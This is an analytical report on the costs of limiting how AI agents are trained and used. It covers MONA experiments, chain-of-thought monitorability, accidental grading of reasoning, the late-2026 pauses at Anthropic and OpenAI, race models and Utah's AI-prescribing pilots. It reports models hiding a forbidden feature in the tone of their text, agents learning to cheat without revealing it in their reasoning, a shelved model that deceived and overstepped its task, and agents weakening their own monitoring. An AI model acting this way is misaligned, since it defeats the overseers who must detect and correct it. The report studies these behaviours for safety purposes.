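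In the loan task, the model first had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model stopped mentioning it but hid it in the tone of the rewrite, for example describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model didn't hide nationality in this way, and scored about as well as is possible without knowing it.

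Both methods received the same rewards at each step, so the improvement came from the shorter horizon rather than better supervision. The protection disappeared when the researchers based approval on results. They let a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task and used the copy's score as the approval. The model being trained then went back to hiding nationality in the summary.

MONA can't stop a trick that fits within a single step, such as code that stores the expected answers to the tests. Training with MONA also reduces performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so a model trained with MONA would probably not have learned it.

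How much a developer gives up by using MONA depends on the scoring rule. MONA can only hurt performance in Go, where the rule is perfect, but it produced a model that was better at programming in the task where the rule was flawed. Even so, a developer whose model scores lower on the measured reward may struggle to persuade managers or customers that the model is better, particularly if they compare rivals by similar measures.

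Approval also takes work. If a person judged all fifty steps in the earlier coding example at 75 cents each, one practice attempt would cost $37.50, and 100,000 attempts would cost $3.75 million. Farquhar and colleagues allow an AI trained on human judgements to do most of the judging, which would be much cheaper, but the model being trained may then learn to exploit the AI judge's mistakes. A compromise is to count real rewards for a few steps ahead before switching to approval. In the camera environment, counting rewards further ahead tended to improve performance but also made cheating more likely.

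The experiments don't measure what developers would give up by using MONA on the long tasks for which customers buy coding agents. Gemini 1.5 Flash is a very old model, and the researchers had to tell it to program badly so that training had something to improve. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably still detect and correct cheating before it did serious harm. OpenAI was slow to notice the attack on Hugging Face, which casts some doubt on that assumption but doesn't show that MONA would have prevented the attack.

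### Leaving a model's written reasoning alone

A narrower limit has gained much more support: developers can reward a model's results without grading its chain of thought. This is the reasoning that current models write out before they answer or act. Leaving it ungraded puts less pressure on the model to make it look good.

In *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025), OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to look for cheating by a more capable coding agent. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions and outputs. But when the researchers penalised suspicious reasoning during training, the agent learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. They argued that developers should avoid training the reasoning directly and accept whatever they lose as a result, which they called a "monitorability tax".

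The developer seems to lose little this way, because it can still reward outcomes and so keeps most of what DeepSeek gained. It does lose control over the text, which may ramble or contain things the company would rather not show to customers.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from competing laboratories and other organisations, asked developers to consider how their decisions affect the usefulness of a model's reasoning for monitoring. Anthropic (2025) stated in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended a similar norm in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), which advises developers, "all else equal", not to train reasoning to look nice. That condition lets each company decide how much performance to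 give up to follow the norm.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI then broke the rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three lapses at Anthropic:

- A technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward system in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.
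- A separate error had already affected Opus 4.6, in fewer than 0.01 percent of episodes, mostly near the end of training.
- Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not settled whether avoiding this was a priority.

In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the problem, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI graders in some of OpenAI's training runs for recent models could read the reasoning of the models they were scoring. OpenAI found this after building a system to scan its past training runs for such errors, and it published evidence that the exposure had not damaged monitorability.

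Preventing these errors takes little effort compared with training a leading model. Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic would have needed a couple of person-weeks to set up a reasonably reliable check. If 8 percent of episodes are faulty, a person who inspects 100 at random has a 99.98 percent chance of seeing at least one faulty episode. If only 0.01 percent are faulty, that chance falls to 1 percent, and raising it to 95 percent would take about 30,000 inspections. A program could do the inspections by changing only the reasoning in each record and seeing whether the score changes.

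The lapses are better evidence of weak procedures than of commercial pressure, since nobody has shown that either company gained anything from them. Competition may have contributed by leaving less time for checks. Redwood points out that Anthropic's safety case for these models did not depend heavily on their reasoning, so protecting that reasoning was not a top priority.

A model's reasoning may not stay informative even if the developer keeps it out of the grading. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their thinking than OpenAI's, mostly for reasons other than these accidents. Anthropic's models don't sharply separate reasoning from output and sometimes think in the output, so rewards for a polished answer can also change how they reason. To prevent this, a developer would have to change how the model works, which is more work than fixing a grader.

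The broader trend is also toward models that are harder to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found in tests of unreleased models that several of the properties that make them monitorable are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two possible causes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what its reasoning reveals. Better text prediction and some changes in model architecture let a model solve more problems without writing any reasoning. OpenAI calls these imperfect measures but expects models to become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

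*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a December post by the pseudonymous writer draganover (2026), collects evidence that improving a model's text prediction consistently improves its ability to work without written reasoning. No restraint in reinforcement learning would prevent this, because the ability comes from the earlier stage of training. The post also cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a looped architecture, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and may add to the effect.

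The monitorability tax, which is the performance a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning readable, is low while the best models need to reason in text anyway, but it may rise. If a new architecture reasons better in internal numbers that nobody can read (some researchers call this "neuralese"), a developer who insists on readable text will have to sell a weaker model.

Researchers disagree about how to write a commitment that would survive commercial pressure. One option is to require that developers can monitor a model well enough, by any method, before it is used. A contributor to *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* prefers a ban on training models that reason in neuralese instead of readable text, because once a company has paid for a model, its safety staff will struggle to win a dispute over whether the evidence of monitorability is good enough. A ban is easier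 to apply because it settles the matter before the money is spent, but it also rules out models that people could have monitored in some other way.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker, Anwar et al., 2026) questions whether developers should aim to leave a model's reasoning alone. It adds a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool one. It improved monitoring in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less useful, including one trained to evade a monitor. If this works on the largest models, developers could repair some of the damage instead of avoiding every cause of it. But reasoning can be informative about an answer without revealing why the model gave it.

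Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) describes preparations for losing this kind of monitoring. If that happened, the company would probably rely on AI control, meaning safeguards meant to work even if the model tries to get around them. Many of those safeguards limit how a model can be used, so a developer that can no longer keep the limit on training may have to tighten what its agents are allowed to do.

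### Training for prediction alone

The most far-reaching proposal is to build advanced AI that has no goals in the world. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues call this Scientist AI. It would develop theories that explain data and use them to answer questions with probabilities, as a weather service does when it forecasts rain, without trying to influence events.

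A system without tools can still influence the world through its answers, so leaving out tools isn't enough to make it harmless in this sense. If people ask whether a bank will fail and publish the answer, a system rewarded for being right could learn to predict failure, because the prediction would start a run on the bank. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a training objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world. They also suggest restricting the system to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to the bank if nobody saw the prediction.

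They claim such a system would still be very useful. It could help human scientists form and test hypotheses, act as a guardrail by estimating whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and help people design more intelligent AI safely. They consider agents particularly dangerous for that last task.

Yue and colleagues' results give some support to the claim that training a model only to predict can make it quite capable, since their base models could already solve many hard problems. But those models needed many attempts and a way to check them, and R1-Zero began at 15.6 percent on the mathematics contest. Scientist AI's training would differ from an ordinary base model's, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Gwern's argument about learning applies more directly. People can run experiments for Scientist AI, but it would learn more slowly than an agent that chooses and runs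 its own.

Customers could also undo the restriction. A programmer could write a short program that asks the system which command is most likely to fix a bug, runs that command, reports the result and asks again. This would turn the predictor into an agent without any retraining. The agent might be less skilful than one trained on outcomes, but Gwern's economic argument suggests that people would build it anyway. A developer would therefore also need to limit how the system is used, for example by banning customers from connecting it to tools.

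Scientist AI is most likely to remain commercially viable under competition as a guardrail, because a company could use it and still sell agents trained on outcomes. The guardrail would have to be about as fast and cheap as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. It would also have to predict the effects of the agent's plans, which may be difficult if the agent learned its strategies from experience the predictor has never had.

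## The pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI shelved a model that had done badly in safety tests, and Anthropic postponed training its next model. Both were competing hard for customers at the time, so their decisions give some idea of what a leading developer gives up by holding back. But the pauses restrict only when a model is trained and who may use it, not what the developer rewards it for.

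### What each company held back

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the company's measures on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run it. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

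Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. For 14 days after it trains each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work from teams that advance the frontier.

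On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal broke the news that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the reasons were that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more inclined to overstep its task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). People had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). So the model's main selling point was autonomy, but deception and overstepping matter most when nobody is approving a model's actions.

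OpenAI kept part of what it had paid for, since it would use the same base model for further research, according to Davis's (2026) summary of the Journal's report. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

| Measure | Company | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model delayed by at least six weeks | Anthropic | Timing of training |
| No general release of new frontier models until misuse filters improve | Anthropic | Release |
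| 14-day wait before a new frontier model is used for capabilities research | Anthropic | Use inside the company |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | OpenAI | Release |
| Development of other models paused in August and September | OpenAI | Timing of training |

The restrictions on release and internal use are limits on use. The training delays change when the training happens but not its content, so they are neither limits on use nor limits on training in the sense used so far. In January Anthropic can reward its next model for finishing long tasks exactly as it would have in November. OpenAI may have changed its rewards to correct GPT-6.1's faults, but shelving the model didn't commit the company to doing so.

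Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything by pausing. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone would blow the whistle. Outsiders would need Anthropic's original training schedule to tell whether the pause changed its plans.

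### What the pauses cost

Anthropic's delay didn't take any product off the market, but the company may lose time against its competitors. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but he doesn't say how much.

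Fortune reported in November, from a securities filing, that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times the figure a year earlier and 47 percent more than in the previous quarter. At that quarterly rate, revenue grows by about 19 percent in six weeks. If the delay pushed all future growth back by six weeks, a quarter that would have brought in $17 billion would bring in about $14.3 billion, a loss of $2.7 billion. That estimate is probably much too high, since a good deal of the growth should come from models already on sale, but it would be too low if customers left for a rival and never came back.

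The delay may also save money. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and blamed it mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Chips that aren't pretraining a model can serve customers instead, though Anthropic may have moved them to its smaller-scale research, which continues.

Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh (2026), *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the price was already volatile, having dipped below the $83 offering price the week before. Still, the shares would hardly have risen if investors had thought the delay ruinous.

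Anthropic had faced a harsher restriction in June. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, recalls that the US government took the company's best models off the market for twenty days, then restricted access to OpenAI's. Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 144 percent in the second quarter, though growth slowed to 47 percent in the third. The restriction may have contributed to the slowdown, but the company was still growing extremely fast. Because the government also restricted OpenAI, customers had less reason to switch than if Anthropic alone had withdrawn its models.

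OpenAI's loss is easier to date. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 17 November, so OpenAI went less than seven weeks without the planned improvement to sell. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it beat OpenAI's previous best model on a measure kept by the research group Epoch AI. On 17 November, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2. OpenAI therefore trailed on that measure for about a week, and it also missed the chance to extend its lead in October.

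Fortune, citing the Wall Street Journal, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. OpenAI had shelved the model just before those two months, but they also brought a stronger model from Anthropic, new disclosures of misbehaving agents and a lawsuit, so the figures can't show how much revenue the shelved model would have earned.

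There is even less direct evidence about customers. Replacing a model usually takes weeks of engineering work, so a customer tempted to leave over a six-week gap might have spent much of that time switching, only to find that the original supplier had caught up. A supplier should therefore lose far fewer customers over a short delay than over a long one.

### Six weeks that amount to two or three days

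The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland and colleagues think this estimate is slightly too low.

The estimate comes from a model of how AI progress speeds up as AI systems take over more AI research. Its inputs are uncertain, so the group reports the median of a wide range of outcomes. The estimate's crucial assumption is that Anthropic's research continues while the pretraining run waits. Researchers can still look for better methods and test them on a smaller scale, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. Their main loss is the new model's help with their research.

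A simplified calculation, separate from the group's own, shows how six weeks can shrink so much. If the new model would have made research faster by a fraction x, then 42 days without it put the research behind by

42x / (1 + x) days.

If the new model would have sped up research by 5 percent, the pause delays research by 2 days. The delay is 3 days for a speedup of about 8 percent, and 21 days if the model would have doubled the pace. On this reasoning, a pause of fixed length delays research more as models become more useful to researchers.

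Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait, provided that Anthropic applies it to every new model throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's latest model separately to estimate the effect on superintelligence:

| Wait before a new model may do AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
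|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (60-day wait) |

The waits add up because each new model has to go through one. But researchers keep working with the best model already in use, and Gould and Bostock point out that it is only slightly behind. In September Amodei had argued that "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk. By this estimate, a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year.

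In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day commitment absurdly small. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and says Amodei proposes slowing to 85 when the only safe course is to stop.

These estimates count only the time gained before dangerous capabilities arrive, but Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks for security and alignment. If 100 of the reassigned staff do such work for six weeks, they will put in 600 person-weeks, or more than 11 years of one person's time. That is ample for procedural fixes, such as a check against accidentally grading Claude's reasoning. Whether the effort succeeds depends on whether the remaining problems are also procedural. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, and if so, six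 weeks will hardly matter, however well they are used.

Because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, the company loses fairly little of its lead, but the delay also gains little time. Pausing research as well would gain more time, but Anthropic would lose more of its lead unless other companies paused too.

### From a letter to a proposed law

Developers have therefore tried to coordinate restraint. In late July, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). The letter did not commit anyone to using those tools. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei, several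 Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's Jain among the signers, and Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress. The plan had three steps: companies would give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Parekh. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies train on, had spoken against slowing down.

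A rival's public agreement is encouraging, but agreeing is easy until somebody has to delay a product. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra about two weeks later, citing the model's test results rather than a shared plan. Jackson praises that decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it, since the public has to live with the result.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is voluntary too. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines should make it easier to check what companies do, but companies can meet them without slowing down.

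Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block releases or training that posed an unacceptable risk. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest period proposed. The difference gives a rough idea of how much longer Amodei thinks a company can wait when its rivals have to wait too.

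Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", the charge that a company is using regulation to burden its competitors. Karpf (2026), who wants AI companies regulated, had already raised a related concern in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it proposed how to slow everyone down.

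Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation draws accusations of regulatory capture. Passages from his November essay, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), can be read as an answer. Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and says that obeying it should not protect companies from liability for harm. A company trying to secure its position would more naturally ask for a single national rule and protection from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with Amodei on both points, though he considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

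The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Risk assessments and audits have fixed costs, which burden a small developer more than one with $17 billion in quarterly revenue. The company with the best new model to use in its research should lose the most from the waiting period, and in late 2026 that could well have been Anthropic.

Another objection is that any American slowdown would help China. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has a large enough advantage to slow down, with about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Lifland doubts that the American lead is long enough for the many years of slowdown that safety would require, and would pause immediately to allow time to negotiate a joint agreement.

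### Caps on computing power and on pretraining

Other proposals would limit the inputs to AI research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes having companies publish how they divide their computing power, having an independent auditor check the figures, and then capping the share that goes to making models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the period of runaway progress by a year, far longer than the waits in Amodei's plan.

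A cap might also be easier for companies to bear than its size suggests, because they could sell the computing power they stopped using for research. In a hypothetical example from Larsen and Dean, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing power and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent. It would have much more capacity to sell at first, but its models would improve more slowly. The audits would also help address the doubt about Anthropic's delay, because outsiders could see whether a company that announced a pause had moved its chips to other research.

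elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while a wait has more effect in the long run.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested shared limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models that predict better than a set level until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but see ways around it. For instance, a model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Companies could also save up better training methods while the limit was in force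 and make a sudden leap when it ended.

Pachocki's limit comes closest to restricting training itself, but it applies only to pretraining. Developers could still reward models for the outcomes of long tasks without restriction. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for this kind of training to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

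## Whether limits on use are cheaper to keep than limits on training

None of the measures that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in late 2026 restricted what training could reward. This may be because a limit on use is less of a commitment, since a vendor can add an approval step in an afternoon and remove it just as quickly. By this argument, a limit on training costs more at first but lasts longer, because changing a setting can't give a model skills it never learned.

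The argument holds for approval steps that a user or vendor controls. But limits on training don't last as long as it implies, and it leaves out limits on use that a third party controls, which can be hard to remove.

### Five tests

| Test | Limit on use (such as an approval step) | Limit on training (such as no reward for final outcomes) |
|---|---|---|
| When does the cost fall? | On every task, as people's time | Partly during training, then on every task, as weaker performance |
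| Who can remove it? | The user, employer or vendor, and sometimes the agent | The developer, and anyone else who can retrain the model |
| How fast? | Seconds for a setting | Probably weeks or months |
| Can outsiders check it? | Easily in a product on sale, hardly at all inside a laboratory | Only with access to training records |
| What does a rival gain by dropping it? | Customers' time, but little if customers can turn the limit off themselves | Skills that the cautious developer's customers can't turn on |

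The cost of a training limit continues after training ends. In the earlier bug-fixing example, the model without outcome training cost eight times as much per fixed bug, and the customer pays that difference on every bug. The developer pays once for the training method, such as for the overseer's judgements that MONA requires.

A developer can also undo a training limit by training the model further. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by training a finished base model with outcome rewards. OpenAI was selling a successor to the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within about seven weeks, though it may have started work on the successor earlier. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can retrain it.

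Relaxing a limit on training is harder to reverse than relaxing a limit on use. A user who turns off approvals can turn them back on the next day and lose nothing. If a developer rewards a model for outcomes and regrets it, the developer has to return to an earlier copy and give up whatever the model has learned since.

How long a limit on use lasts depends on who controls it. Many Claude Code users turned off their approval prompts before Anthropic changed the default, and some of OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring. But a vendor can give control to someone else, as GitHub did when it let companies stop their staff from skipping approvals.

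Anyone can buy a coding agent and count how often it asks for permission, but outsiders could not observe the internal test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Limits on training are even harder to check, since Anthropic and OpenAI each accidentally broke their own rule against grading a model's reasoning.

Limits on training are more likely than limits on use to drive customers to a rival. A customer who dislikes approval prompts can usually turn them off and stay with the same vendor, but one who needs a more skilful model has to go elsewhere. One exception is the rule against grading a model's reasoning during training. A rival gains little by dropping this rule, which probably helps explain why so many developers accept it.

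### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how competition affects the level of safety that developers choose. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and precautions slow them down.

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

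The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with dropping precautions. If μ is 0.1, the largest possible advantage in skill is worth a tenth of what a rival gains by dropping all precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth es more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is esε/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. Gain and loss are equal when

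s = μ/(en),

or the teams choose complete safety if μ/(en) is above 1. With more rivals, each team has less chance of winning, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier.

The formulas for this and two other cases give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
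| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader sets its safety at its lead over the runner-up divided by e, so a leader with a close rival takes hardly any precautions.

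Armstrong and colleagues also found exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many others. When the importance of skill (μ) is 10 and enmity (e) is 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. When enmity is low and skill matters little, the race can also be safer if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own.

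The model doesn't distinguish between kinds of limit, but μ can be used to compare them. Dropping an approval step doesn't change an AI system's skills, which resembles a high μ, while dropping a limit on training may make the system much more capable, which resembles a low μ. In a race to build the most capable system, limits on training should therefore come under more pressure than limits on use.

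Sellers of agents have less reason to cut corners than the teams in this race in one respect, because they share the market and compete again next month, so one loss is rarely final. They have more reason in another, because a real company can leave much of the harm from a disaster to outsiders, while in the model a disaster is as bad for the winner as for everyone else. The model also gives teams no way to check each other's precautions. A team that learns a rival is just behind is encouraged to cut corners, but seeing that the rival still keeps its limits could encourage the team to keep its own.

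### When a developer keeps a limit

A simple condition covers the case of a company that cares only about money. Let R be its yearly revenue from an agent, d the share of this that it expects to lose to rivals because of a limit, H the harm that the limit prevents each year, and p the share of that harm that it expects to pay for. It keeps the limit while

dR < pH.

In an illustrative case, a developer earns $1 billion a year from an agent. A mandatory approval step would reduce that revenue by 2 percent, or $20 million, and prevent $100 million of harm a year, mostly in small accidents. The developer expects to pay for 30 percent of that harm, or $30 million, which is more than the revenue it would lose, so it keeps the step.

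Suppose a limit on training makes the agent less capable, which reduces revenue by 15 percent, or $150 million, but also prevents a 1 percent yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster, or $100 million of expected harm. The developer could pay at most $3 billion before going bankrupt, so the limit saves it only $30 million a year in expected liability. That is less than the lost revenue, so the developer drops the limit, although it prevents as much expected harm as the limit on use.

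The developer would also drop the approval step if users approved most requests without reading them and the step prevented only $40 million of harm, because the liability it avoids would fall to $12 million. But d can be negative if enough buyers want a human check, as many seemed to after the summer's incidents.

When a rule binds every developer, customers have no less restricted rival to turn to. The developer then loses only the sales to people who stop using agents for some of their work. With illustrative figures for that loss, the results are:

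| | Revenue lost per year | Liability avoided per year | Keeps the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval step, rivals unrestricted | $20 million | $30 million | Yes |
| Approval step, rule binds all | $5 million | $30 million | Yes |
| Training limit, rivals unrestricted | $150 million | $30 million | No |
| Training limit, rule binds all | $20 million | $30 million | Yes |

A common rule therefore matters most for limits on training, but it also gives companies a reason to cheat. A company that secretly broke the training rule might win $150 million a year from rivals that obeyed it while taking on $30 million of expected liability, a net gain of $120 million. To make cheating unprofitable, the fine would have to exceed $600 million if inspectors catch one violator in five, or $150 million if they catch four in five.

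### Utah's prescribing pilots

Medicine already has a limit on use that applies to everyone. Perrone (2026) explains in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that state and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah has a programme that lets officials waive such rules for particular companies, so an AI company there has to apply for autonomy, and the state decides how fast to grant it.

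Nolla Health, a New York company, received permission in October 2026 to have AI issue first prescriptions for acne treatments. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of review. The last column below is illustrative and assumes that a physician takes three minutes per case and costs $150 an hour.

| Patients | Review | Cost per prescription |
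|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | $15.00 |
| Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | $7.50 |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month | $0.75 |

In the last stage, a physician also reviews every case with a side effect or a referral to a human. Nolla charges patients from $4.99 a month, so on these assumptions the first stage's review costs about three months of fees per patient. The total is an affordable $1,500 for 100 patients, but it would be $1.5 million for 100,000 prescriptions. Reviewing only the sample of those prescriptions would cost $75,000. The company can afford strict review at the start partly because it expects the review to become lighter.

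The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. These thresholds would catch frequent errors but could miss rare ones. If physicians would accept an AI's decisions only 90 percent of the time, it would have about a 6 percent chance of reaching 95 agreements in 100 cases. If none of the first 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3 percent. After 500 patients without serious harm, it could still be as high as 0.6 percent. That may be good enough for acne creams, but it would be weak evidence for a riskier drug.

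Nolla can't loosen the review by itself. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any change to the plan and bars the company from using its exemption for other services. Tightening the review is much faster. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. The state can also end a pilot at any time and for any reason. A coding agent's settings are close to the reverse, since people can drop a check in seconds and may never restore it.

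The rules also change the commercial condition. Rivals need their own agreements to offer AI prescriptions, so Nolla has less reason to fear losing patients to a company that skips the physicians. Nolla's agreement also forbids terms of service that limit its liability for physical harm, which raises p. In the approval example, if a company used its terms to halve p, the approval step would cost $20 million but avoid only $15 million of liability, so the company would drop it.

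An earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for $4, shows that this protection can be incomplete. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites medical researchers who found that Doctronic's terms cap damages and require individual arbitration. The Utah Office of AI Policy says that its pilots leave patients' legal remedies intact and that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Patients may therefore have the right to sue but find it difficult to exercise.

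In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The state refused on the grounds that physicians were still reviewing every renewal before it went to a pharmacy (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The board only advises the Department of Commerce, so the doctors on it could not stop the pilot themselves.

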